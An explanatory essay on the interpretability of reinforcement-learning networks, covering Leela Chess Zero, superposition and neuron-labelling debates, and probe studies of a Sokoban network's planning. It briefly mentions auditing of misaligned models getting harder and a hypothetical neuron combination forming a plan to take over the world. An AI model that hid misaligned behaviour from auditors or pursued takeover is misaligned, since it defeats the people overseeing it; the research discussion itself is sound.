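# Why neural networks trained by reinforcement learning are hard to explain, and what follows from using their results anyway

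## What reinforcement learning produces, and what it would mean to explain it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number (the reward) that measures how well it did, and changes so that its later actions collect more reward. Engineers now mostly use it with neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers. The combination has produced strong players of board and video games, new algorithms and proofs, suggestions for medical treatment, and language models that work through problems in writing. The people who train such a network decide what earns reward, but they do not write the method the network uses to earn it, and after training they often cannot say what that method is.

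Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, contains a network of this kind. It takes in one board position and returns a probability for every legal move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) report in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the network has 109 million adjustable numbers and, with no further calculation to help it, a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which few human players reach. Nobody wrote down the chess knowledge behind its moves. Anyone can give the network a position and get a good move, but it gives no reason for the move. Jenner and colleagues investigated the open question of whether such a network works through future moves internally, as a human player does, or relies on many rules of thumb about the current position. They found look-ahead in certain difficult positions and do not claim it for the rest.

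### A robot in a corridor

A much smaller learner, a robot in a corridor of five squares, is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The robot starts on square 2 and moves one square left or right at each step. Entering square 5, which has a charger, earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. Every other move earns 0. The robot's *policy* is the rule that turns its situation into an action, or into a probability for each action. On square 3, the policy might be "right with probability 0.7, left with probability 0.3". Researchers write the first probability as π(right | 3) = 0.7. The corridor is short enough for a table with one row per square to hold the whole policy.

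The reward here is an *outcome reward*, which depends only on the final result and not on the steps that led there. Suppose the robot goes right, left, right, right, right, reaches the charger and receives a reward of 1. The move to the left was wasted, but the reward does not distinguish it from the other four moves. The learner can discover the waste only by comparing many runs, and only if later rewards count for less. The usual method is a discount, which multiplies a reward by, say, 0.9 for each step of waiting. From the start, the wandering run is then worth about 0.66 and the direct one 0.81. For a robot that always goes right, the discounted reward to come is 1 from square 4, 0.9 from square 3, 0.81 from square 2 and 0.729 from square 1. These forecasts are the *values* of the squares. Many learning programs estimate them alongside the policy, because they provide a signal long before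 the robot gets near the charger.

In supervised learning, by contrast, someone who knows the corridor labels each square with the correct move, and training fits the policy to those labels. A reinforcement learner receives a reward only for the action it took, and that reward does not show whether another action would have done better. The learner therefore has to explore, which means trying actions that do not currently look best, and it learns mostly from the record of its own attempts.

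The person who chose a label may be able to explain why, whereas a reinforcement learner's tendency to go right on square 3 comes from perhaps thousands of runs that happened to turn out better. Labels do not guarantee a network we can understand, since they specify the output but not how the network computes it. But they at least tie its behaviour to something a person has already done.

### From a table to a network

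A table is impractical when there are too many situations to list. Chess has far more positions than any table could hold, and a robot with a camera would need a row for every possible image. In such cases, a neural network replaces the table. It receives the situation as a list of numbers, which it passes through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called *weights*, adds up the products and passes on the result, often after replacing a negative result with zero.

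Suppose one unit in the robot's network receives the distances to the left and right walls, with weights of 0.5 and −1. When the robot is three metres from the left wall and one from the right, the unit computes 0.5 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 0.5. When the robot is one metre from the left wall and three from the right, the unit computes 0.5 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −2.5, which becomes 0 because it is negative. The results, 0.5 and 0, are *activations*, the numbers a network computes internally for a particular input. Training adjusts the weights in small steps towards higher reward. Once the network is in use, the weights stay fixed and only the activations vary. This unit is easy to interpret because it responds near the right-hand end. Leela's network has 109 million weights, none of them labelled, and single units in large networks often contribute to several features at once.

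Games add an opponent. In *self-play* a program learns by playing against copies of itself, so its opponent improves at the same rate as it does. For example, two robots could share the corridor with a crate nine squares from the end. They take turns pushing it one or two squares, and whoever pushes it onto the last square wins. One program can play both sides, receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and learn the game without seeing a human play it.

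Leela learned by self-play combined with search. The method comes from DeepMind's AlphaZero, and *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes it plainly. The network has two outputs, a policy over moves and a value for the position. The search uses the policy to choose which continuations to try, applies the value estimate to the positions it reaches, and carries those estimates back to the move under consideration. A move with a high initial probability can become less favored when the search finds a strong reply. Training fits the value output to the final result of the game and the policy output to the share of visits that the search gave each move, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains.

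A win or a loss affects Leela's move probabilities only indirectly, through the value estimates that steer the search. This resembles learning from labels in one respect, because the policy has a target for every position. But the program's own search produces that target, and no person chose it or could give a reason for it.

### What would count as an explanation

The crate game has a short theory. A player who leaves the crate a multiple of three squares from the end can always win, because after each push of one or two squares by the opponent, the player can bring the total to three, until no squares remain. Now suppose that a trained network gives the winning push at each of the six distances, up to nine, where one exists. It might have stored six separate answers, or it might compute something equivalent to the remainder after division by three. Nobody watching it play on nine squares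 could tell which. A corridor of thirty squares would show the difference, because the rule would still give winning pushes at distances for which the network had no stored answer.

An *explanation* here means an account of the process that produced an output, one that is true of the system and that a person can use. "Leave a multiple of three" explains why the push is good. Whether it also explains why the network chose the push depends on what the weights compute. These two questions are easy to confuse in chess, because a strong player can often find a good reason for a program's move afterward, though nothing inside the program may correspond to that reason. A complete printout of the weights and the arithmetic is true of the system, but nobody can use it.

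Explanations also differ in what they cover. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain the whole policy, one stretch of behaviour, or a single action in a single situation. Some researchers avoid the problem by learning a readable policy from the start, such as a decision tree or a short set of rules. Others train an opaque network first and then fit a readable surrogate that imitates it. In the crate game, a decision tree could make the same pushes as the network but choose them in a different way, and it would then mislead wherever the two ways of choosing differ.

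Jenna Burrell, writing in 2016 about machine learning, distinguished three reasons why a person may fail to see how a system reaches its results: a company or a state hides the workings, the person cannot read code, or the computation does not match human reasoning, which defeats even an expert with full access. Of these, only the third applies to Leela. The program is open source, under version 3 or later of the GPL licence, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, so its workings are not secret. Jenner and colleagues are specialists with full access to the network, and they still needed experiments to learn anything about its method. *Opacity*, for a trained network, means that people can see the inputs, the outputs and even the weights but cannot say why the network produced a particular output.

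One of the tools researchers use to work on this is the *probe*, a simple model trained to read a chosen piece of information from a network's activations, such as the crate's distance from the nearest multiple of three. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it.

An *intervention* is a deliberate change to activations or weights, made to test whether behaviour changes as an explanation predicts. Jenner and colleagues use a version called activation patching. They run the network on a position and on a slightly altered copy, replace some of the activations in the original run with those from the altered run, and measure how much the output changes.

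A *saliency map* is a picture, such as a chessboard with some squares highlighted, that marks the parts of an input said to have mattered most to an output. Different methods can produce different maps because they rest on different assumptions about what "mattered" means.

### Grounds for relying on an answer

People rely on many things they cannot explain, and they are often right to. An explanation is only one reason to rely on something. Suppose a car will not start, and a mechanic says the battery is flat because someone left the lights on overnight. The driver can test this explanation by checking whether the headlamps are dim and whether jump leads start the engine. She also knows to make sure the lights are off in future.

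Anyone can check a finished sudoku without knowing whether the solver reasoned, guessed or copied the answer. They only have to confirm that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the printed clues are unchanged. This is an *independent check*, a test of an output that does not require knowing how it was produced. It works for sudoku because the rules fully define a solution and because checking takes much less work than solving. Most questions in medicine or business lack at least one of these properties.

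People take a headache tablet because it has helped them and patients in trials before, though they can't confirm by inspecting it that it will work this time. They are relying on a *track record*, which is evidence from past results that a system tends to be right. A track record supports trusting the system in a new case only to the extent that the case resembles the past ones and someone counted the failures carefully.

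A player studying with Leela may have different reasons for trusting different moves. If the network proposes a forced mate in two, she can check every legal reply and confirm the mate herself. She can't practically do that for a quiet opening move, so if she plays it, she is relying on Leela's rating.

Using answers now and leaving the explanation for later creates what Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, calls intellectual debt. In *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain (2019) wrote that we take on this debt when we accept a machine's answers "without independently trying to ascertain the theories that might animate them". He adapted the term from technical debt, the hidden work that builds up when engineers patch a system in haste. His main comparison is with drugs, since laboratories have long tested substances by trial and error and kept the ones that worked. In a later book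 chapter, also titled *Intellectual Debt*, he dates the discovery of aspirin to 1897 and the explanation of how it works to 1995, and he quotes the leaflet for modafinil, a wakefulness drug, which gives its mechanism as unknown. He sees the same pattern in machine learning. The builders of Inception, Google's image classifier, know how they built it but not how it gets a particular image right.

Zittrain gives three reasons to worry when people rely on systems without ever learning how they work. The first is that people find it hard to predict what such a system will do in unusual situations, as in the crate problem. The second is that research money may shift from theory to finding answers. The third is that systems may use one another's outputs as inputs. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found a book about flies on sale at Amazon for more than $1.7 million. One seller was setting its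 price at 99.83% of a rival's, while the rival set its own at 127.059% of the first seller's, so each round of adjustment raised both prices by roughly 27%. The story is limited evidence about opaque systems, because both rules were simple enough for Eisen to work out from a few days of prices. Zittrain infers that thousands of interacting systems without such readable rules would be much harder to untangle, which seems right, though this example does not prove it.

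He still thinks unexplained answers can be worth using, and writes that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. He asks for a record of where people have used such answers, so that researchers can look for the explanations that matter most. He would worry far more about health predictions than about pizza recipes.

The debt metaphor is weak in one respect, because a debt can in principle be repaid, while the missing explanation might not exist in a form people can understand. Zittrain comes close to this point himself when he cites the philosopher David Weinberger for the possibility that some relationships in nature are predictable, given enough computing power, but do not reduce to any theory a person could hold in mind. The same could be true of a trained network. The crate game's theory fits in a sentence, but nobody knows how long the shortest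 true and usable account of Leela's play would be, or whether there is one.

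## Why the trained network is hard to read

Developers often say that they grow a neural network rather than design it. Alex Mallen, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, says that the makers of ordinary software have far more control over its specific behaviour (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Trained networks are hard to read partly because they are trained by reward and partly because of how they store what they learn. The second difficulty would remain under any method of training. The role of reward is easier to examine, because the simplest case of the training rule takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

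### What one update records

The simplest rule for learning from reward is the *policy gradient*. After an action and its reward, the program adjusts its weights as follows:

change in weights = step size × reward × gradient of log π(action taken)

The gradient has one entry for each weight, giving the rate at which the logarithm of the action's probability changes as that weight increases. The rule therefore moves all the weights in the direction that makes the action just taken more likely, and moves them further when the reward is larger.

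Suppose a robot has two possible actions, A and B, and only two weights, one score for each action. Both scores start at 0. The policy turns them into probabilities by raising the number e to each score and dividing each result by their sum, so π(A) = e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁰) = 0.5. The gradient entry for the chosen action's score is 1 minus that action's probability, and the entry for the other score is the negative of the other action's probability, which gives 0.5 and −0.5.

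Suppose the robot takes A and receives a reward of 1, with a step size of 0.1. A's score rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and B's score falls by the same amount. The scores are now 0.05 and −0.05, and A's probability has risen from 0.50 to about 0.525.

Those two numbers don't record why A was good. Even if B would have earned the same reward, A is slightly more likely next time because the robot happened to try it first. Such accidents average out across many learners, but not necessarily within one. Two copies of a program that differ only in their random draws can therefore learn different habits. For example, separate training runs of AlphaZero settled on different openings.

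The wandering run from the corridor loses even more information. The robot went right, left, right, right, right, so it moved off square 3 once in each direction. Suppose every square has its own pair of scores, all starting at 0, and the program applies the updates for the whole run at the end, each multiplied by the final reward of 1. The two updates for square 3 push the same scores by 0.05 in opposite directions, so the row for that square ends up exactly as if the robot had never gone there. With the discount, the later move to the right counts for 0.9 and the earlier move to the left for 0.729, so the probability of going right rises from 0.50 to about 0.504.

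A trained policy is the sum of a huge number of adjustments like these, and nobody can recover the individual adjustments from the sum. The problem is worse for a network than for a table, because a network uses the same weights in every situation. An update that follows a good result in one chess position also changes the network's behaviour in positions that have little to do with it. Practical programs usually subtract a forecast from the reward, so a reward of 1 where the program expected 0.8 counts as only 0.2. This makes learning steadier, but the update still uses a single number, with no information about why the result was better or worse than expected.

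The final result of a game only loosely constrains the method a network learns. A win, a draw or a loss provides at most about 1.6 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If a teacher instead labelled the best of 30 legal moves on each of 40 turns, the labels could provide up to about 4.9 bits per turn, or nearly 200 for the game. A network that learns only from results needs many more games, and very different methods can earn the same reward in all of them, like the stored answers and the general rule in the crate game. The method is also loosely constrained when a language model writes several pages of reasoning and receives an outcome reward for the final answer.

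### Reasons that lie ahead, and data the learner made

The right action now may depend on something the robot will do much later. Suppose the charger on square 5 has a lock and the key lies on square 1. The best move from square 2 is left, away from the charger, and the reward comes four moves later. A saliency map for the first move can mark only what the network receives at that moment, such as the robot's position and the fact that it has no key. If the charger is out of the camera's view, the map cannot mark it, even though the charger is the reason to fetch the key.

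The network may internally represent the whole trip to the key and back, or it may have only learned to go left when the robot has no key. The two policies behave identically until someone moves the key. Jenner and colleagues had to change Leela's activations to settle a similar question, and other researchers have partly answered it for a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

A reinforcement learner learns from its own attempts, so its early habits affect what it can learn later. Suppose the corridor no longer has a key and lock but extends to the left, with a second charger, worth 2, four squares left of the start. A robot that goes left or right with equal probability goes straight to the better charger in one run out of 16, since 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. Suppose a few early successes at the nearer charger then lower the probability of going left to 0.2 on every square, including squares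 the robot has hardly visited, because the network's weights are shared across squares. The chance of a straight run to the better charger drops to 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or one in 625. The robot keeps collecting its reward of 1, and the new data contain less and less about the left-hand side.

An investigator who asks why a robot never goes left may not be able to tell from the weights whether it tried going left many times without success or hardly tried it at all. With a network trained on labelled examples, she could at least search the training set for similar cases. In reinforcement learning, the data comes from a long series of earlier policies, each replaced at the next update, and in self-play the opponents change too. If the developers kept complete logs, she could replay some of this history, but she would have millions of games to review.

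### More features than neurons

Even with a perfect record of the training, an investigator would have to work out what the finished network computes. She might begin with single units, or neurons, and look for the *feature* each one represents, meaning a property of the input such as "wall ahead". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the *superposition* hypothesis, which holds that models encode more features than their internal representations have dimensions. With more features than neurons, single neurons would take part in several features, making them harder to interpret than if every feature had its own neuron.

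Two neurons are enough to show how it works. Treat their activations as the two coordinates of a point on a sheet of paper, and let the robot's network represent three features as arrows from the centre, 120 degrees apart:

- wall ahead: (1, 0)
- low battery: (−0.5, 0.87)
- person in view: (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are present, the network adds their arrows. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies each of the two activations by that feature's matching coordinate, adds the products, and replaces a negative result with zero.

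| Features present | Activations of the two neurons | Reading for wall | Reading for battery | Reading for person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Battery | −0.5, 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wall and battery | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, its reading is accurate. When two are present, each reading drops to half its proper strength because the arrows partly oppose each other, an effect called interference. When all three are present, the arrows cancel, and the later layer receives the same input as it would from an empty room.

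The arrangement can still be worthwhile if the features are rare. If each one is present in 1% of situations, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about 3 situations in 10,000. The network can then represent a third feature, with errors in only those few cases. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example with five concepts in two neurons, where "dog" is an activation of 0.5 in one neuron and 0 in the other, and "apple" is 1 and 0.5. Adding more features increases interference. Five evenly spaced arrows are 72 degrees apart, so one feature alone produces a false reading of 0.31 for each of its neighbours, and the network needs a threshold to remove it.

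The first neuron in the table becomes more active for a wall and less active for a low battery or a person. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Someone who looked only at its highest activations would label it "wall" and miss its responses to the battery and the person.

Researchers have often observed polysemantic neurons, but these observations do not establish that superposition causes them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that such neurons also appear in models with spare capacity, which have enough room to represent their features separately. Small artificial models do show the trade-off between capacity and interference, but nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a full-sized trained model comes from superposition.

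*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a more realistic test than those artificial models allow. The researchers took a layer of 8,192 neurons, only a few of which are active at a time, from a model trained on ordinary text. They then trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce its outputs. The small layer reached a normalised squared error of 0.078, which they count as a faithful approximation. So a layer can do roughly the work of one eight times as wide, as the hypothesis requires. But a commercial language model learns from text, with no wider layer to copy, so the experiment cannot show that such a model ends up as a compressed version of some larger network.

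If superposition is common, it makes sense to look for the arrows rather than the neurons. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, did this with *sparse autoencoders*. These are separate networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few items from a long list of learned features. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that researchers found readable features in a 512-neuron model in 2023, but that the method had proved disappointing by 2024–2025. Different teams got different lists from the same model. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" could respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no apparent connection. According to *Methodological disaster zone*, sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for interpretability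 methods.

Meanwhile the models were becoming harder to check from the outside. VandeHei and Allen quote Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, as writing in September 2026 that auditing models for misaligned behaviour "is starting to get really hard". He expects auditors to need new techniques, possibly based on interpretability, to keep up.

### Cammarata and the cat-and-car neuron

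Nick Cammarata helped make the case for superposition and now thinks the field misread the evidence. He co-wrote a 2020 paper on the neurons of vision models, and in 2023 he started a project at OpenAI to label the neurons of language models automatically. He had moved to the interpretability company Goodfire by 15 October 2026, when he published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The blogger thezvi quotes it at length in *I Can See Everything*.

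Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, a version of Google's Inception image classifier. The neuron responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and for years researchers cited it as a case of one neuron representing two unrelated concepts. Cammarata looked at the images again for something they might have in common and concluded that the neuron detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

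The images that leave the neuron inactive matter as much as the ones that activate it, because a determined person can find a common thread in almost any collection. *The Beauty of Something Grown* unintentionally illustrates this with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, all of which turn out to be produced in Italy. The example is meant to impress the reader with its hidden order, but it should also make the reader a little suspicious. A description found after the fact becomes credible when it correctly predicts responses to new inputs, including which ones will produce no response. "V shape" makes such predictions, and the dobermann and the snail are evidence for it.

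Cammarata thinks a neuron starts with one pattern during training and grows offshoots, which he calls recursive generalization. One language-model neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would call the neuron polysemantic. Another neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses in an encoding called Base64. Cammarata at first thought this mixture was arbitrary, but when he decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words there too. He now thinks of a neuron less as representing a thing and more as a gate that lets some signals through to a region of the network and holds others back.

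He and his colleagues also carried out a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large language model whose weights Alibaba has made public. They counted *neuron poles*, the positive and negative ends of each neuron's activity. They estimate that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A neuron that means one thing when positive and another when negative therefore counts as two poles with one job each. This is defensible because the two ends affect later layers differently, but it is a looser standard than requiring a whole neuron to have one meaning.

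The 90% is not comparable to the 1.7% from Cammarata's 2023 project, as thezvi points out, though news reports often set them side by side. The 1.7% is for GPT-2 XL, a much older model with 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using modern AI tools, now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from that same model. The sample's margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance cannot explain the jump from 1.7%. The tools are better, and the standard for "one main meaning" may also be looser, but the published numbers don't show how much each contributed.

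Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* mentions a revision of 30 October in which Cammarata clarifies that the famous neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. The remaining disagreement over that neuron is about wording. A critic can say it has two meanings with a common origin, while Cammarata says it has one meaning with two main instances.

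Other researchers had reached a more limited version of his conclusion by measurement. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a description of a language model using its own neurons can be as sparse as one using a sparse autoencoder's features. A researcher who wants to trace a behaviour to a few parts therefore does not necessarily need the autoencoder.

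In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 publicly available *transcoders*. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce what a layer does to its input rather than just the layer's activations. Many of the learned features were near copies of single neurons. In the later layers of the Gemma models, these copies made up 57.9% of all feature activity in the smallest model and 82.8% in the largest. They also tended to reappear when a transcoder was retrained from a different random start, while the other features varied more. This may partly explain why teams got different lists, as described earlier.

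They also tested how well a neuron's activations fit a single meaning. For the strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as learned features, but their scores dropped noticeably when weaker activations were included. Cammarata's 90% and the older reports of tangled neurons can therefore both be accurate, since the result depends on how many of the weaker activations the researcher ignores. How much this matters depends on whether the weak activations affect behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the 50 or so strongest neurons, after a small learned correction, reproduced a model's predictions better than transcoders did, which suggests that the strong ones account for most of the model's behaviour.

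Their results for specific two-word phrases were less favourable to neurons. They looked for detectors of 1,500 such phrases. The strongest example for the best-matching transcoder feature contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the strongest example for the best-matching neuron almost never did. In a newer model with many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1%. A dense model can evidently tell such phrases apart without giving each its own neuron, so some information seems to be spread over many neurons. The copied neurons were also scarce in early layers, possibly because neurons there are more polysemantic.

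Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis, and a technical companion paper has not yet appeared. Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February, clearly benefits if interpretability looks tractable. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. On present evidence, Cammarata is probably right that people gave up on single neurons too early. The stronger claim, that networks hardly use superposition, fits poorly with the results on word pairs.

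### When every part has a label

Nanda's other objection is that even a correct label for every neuron would not guarantee a complete picture, because neurons act together. In Hindustan Times, he gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and a computation can involve more than two. Cammarata expects the work to get easier as it proceeds, since each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can be doing, much as the finished part of a crossword helps with the rest. Both may be right, because explaining neurons could get steadily easier without ruling out a rare and dangerous combination.

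Guarantees of this kind also have a mathematical limit. Suppose the robot has many yes-or-no sensors, and its maker says that it turned left because the battery was low and the door was shut. Read strictly, this means that the robot would have turned left whatever its other sensors showed. With 30 other sensors, there are about a billion combinations to check. With 300, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many for any computer to try one by one.

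A cleverer method might avoid trying every sensor setting, but it could not be fast for every network without solving a famous open problem. A unit that computes x + y − 1, and replaces a negative result with zero, gives 1 only when x and y are both 1, so it works as a logical "and". A unit that computes 1 − x works as "not". An engineer can combine these units into a network that represents any formula of elementary logic. Such a network gives the same output for every sensor setting exactly when the formula is always true or always false. Computer scientists know of no method that checks this quickly for all formulas, and most believe that none exists. Finding the smallest set of facts that guarantees an output is no easier, because that set is empty exactly when the output never changes, so finding it would also settle whether the output ever changes.

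This argument concerns the worst case, which an engineer can construct on purpose. Training might produce networks that are much easier to analyse. People can also accept less than a guarantee. If the robot's maker tries 10,000 random combinations of the other sensors and the robot turns left every time, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 combinations in 10,000 would make it do anything else. That may be enough for a cleaning robot, but it is much weaker protection against an opponent who can search for the exceptions, or in a setting where the exceptions matter most.

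### What reward adds to the difficulty

Neither the spread of features over neurons nor this limit depends on reinforcement learning. InceptionV1 learned from labelled images and GPT-2 XL learned by predicting the next piece of human text, and researchers found both hard to read. The argument from logic concerns only how the units are connected, however the weights were learned.

Training by reward changes where a network's behaviour comes from. Imagine two new chess networks with the same design, one trained to copy grandmasters' moves and the other to copy Leela's. Their neurons might be equally tangled. But an investigator puzzled by a move from the first network could look up the games behind it and perhaps ask a grandmaster what the idea was. The second network's moves come from Leela, which learned from millions of games that its earlier versions played against themselves.

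If Cammarata's findings from image and language models also hold for networks that play games, better ways of reading neurons would help with both networks. An investigator could identify the neurons behind a puzzling move and test them by intervention. To explain a policy, she would also have to follow the computation forward to the later moves that make the present one worthwhile, and find out how the policy behaves in situations missing from the training data because its own moves never led to them.

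## A puzzle-solving network whose planning was partly decoded

Researchers have come closest to this kind of explanation with a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a robot pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The network, a design called DRC(3,3), has 1.29 million weights, about one for every 85 in Leela's network. Several teams studied such networks between 2019 and 2025. They first noticed that the networks played as if they planned, and later read parts of the planning method directly from the weights. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, call their account partial, but they know of no more detailed description of a network this complex.

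### The game and the network

The robot moves up, down, left or right. If it walks into a box and the square beyond is free, the box moves one square in the same direction. The robot can't pull, so a box that it pushes into a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. *PACE* (2026) contrasts this with sliding-tile puzzles, where a player can undo any mistake. Suppose the board looks like this, with more walls all around it:

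| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | robot | | |
| 2 | | box | | |
| 3 | | | wall | wall |
| 4 | | | | target |

The robot can solve the puzzle in six moves. It goes down twice, which pushes the box to b4, then left and down to a4, then right twice, which pushes the box through c4 onto the target. If the robot instead walks round to a2 and pushes the box right twice, the box lands on d2, with a wall to its right and another below. The box is then stuck, because the robot would have to stand inside one of those walls to move it.

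The levels used in the research are 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls, and have four boxes. The network that Taufeeque and his co-workers studied received 10 points of reward for finishing a level, 1 for each box pushed onto a target and −1 for each box pushed off one, and it lost 0.1 at every step. The reward therefore depended on more than the outcome. Rewarding single boxes can encourage a mistake that makes the level impossible to finish, because pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target may block the way for another.

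The network's core has three layers, each with 32 *channels*. A channel is a grid of activations with one number for every square of the board. A layer updates the number on a square mainly from the numbers on that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Researchers call these small blocks of shared weights *kernels*. The network runs its three layers three times before each move, for nine rounds of calculation, and carries its activations over to the next move as a memory.

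Leela's search program uses the rules of chess to try out sequences of moves. The Sokoban network has no such program and no copy of the rules, and it is never trained to predict the next position. Researchers call this kind of learning *model-free*. If the network plans, it had to learn to do so from reward alone.

### From planning-like play to a plan

Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the design in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) and judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from fairly few examples, and do better with more time to think. Their network solved 99% of unseen levels in the easiest of three grades. After training on only 10,000 levels, it did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on those it had practised. Although all its training levels had four boxes, its performance dropped by only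 3.5% on levels with seven. To give the network more time to calculate, they held the robot still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, and its performance on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%.

A network that plans would produce these results, but so might one that uses a large set of rules of thumb that need several rounds of calculation to settle. As in the crate game on a short corridor, researchers could not tell the two apart by watching the network play, so they had to look inside it.

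In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) and fitted probes to its activations. For each square, the most useful probe predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it, if any did. It correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

The researchers then changed the activations so that the probe would read a different direction, and checked whether the box went that way. It did in 49.3% of cases on average. Some of these pushes would have led straight to a dead end, and the network tended not to make them. When the researchers counted a success if any of the three other directions worked without an obvious dead end, the rate rose to 82.5%. A similar probe for the robot's own direction also predicted well, but changing the activations it read altered the robot's move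 in only 20.7% of cases, even by the more generous count. Those activations evidently contained the information, but the network did not rely on it much there.

The robot also sometimes walks in a small loop back to where it was without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. The team found 13,702 such loops on the medium levels, most of them beginning in the first five steps. They think the loops give the network time to work out a plan before it does something irreversible. If so, waiting should make the loops unnecessary. Holding the robot still for the first six steps removed about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of waiting steps, the robot then followed its original route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

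The rewards make this habit easy to understand, and nobody had to design it. A four-step loop reduces the total reward by 0.4, and finishing a level adds 10, so the loop is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than four percentage points. Some loops are probably accidents, though, since a quarter of the early ones remained.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the same question in parallel, using a separately trained network of the same design. By their criteria, a network must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them to count as planning.

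For the first condition, Bush's team used probes that read only the 32 activations of one layer at one square. A probe is itself a trained model and may add some predictive power of its own, as *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes. The team therefore trained the same kind of probe on the raw board for comparison. According to *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a plain-language summary of the work, the raw-board probes scored 0.2 for the robot's direction and 0.25 for the boxes, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The probes that read activations scored above 0.8 and 0.86. So most of their accuracy came from what the network had computed, rather than from the probes themselves.

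For the second condition, the researchers drew the probe's predictions as arrows on the board and watched them change between rounds of calculation. Chains of arrows grew forward from boxes and backward from targets. In one level, the chains first led two boxes to the same target, and then one chain switched to a target that the other box could not reach. In another, the shortest route ran along a corridor, but the box would have kept the robot from getting below it to push it up, and the arrows moved to a longer route. These examples are suggestive, but the researchers chose them by eye, so the evidence for evaluation was weaker than the rest.

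To test whether the plans steer the robot, the researchers built 400 levels with a short route and a long one, half for the robot's own path and half for a box's. The robot normally takes the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route and its pattern for the desired direction to the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the robot took the long route in 98.8% of the levels for its own path and 80.6% of those for a box's. With random patterns of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. The 27.8% baseline is surprisingly high and varied greatly between random patterns, so a success rate of about a third would have been very weak evidence that the plans steer the robot.

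### Reading the method from the weights

A probe can show that a plan exists without showing how the network makes it. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of their network one at a time and found that they could read many of them without a probe. In a "box down" channel, for instance, a high activation on a square means that a box on that square will later move down. They counted 20 channels of this kind for boxes, 10 for the robot, and 29 that combine several directions, and called these 59 the *path channels*. Of the other 37, eight mainly mark targets and other objects, eight carry the robot's next move, and 21 have no label.

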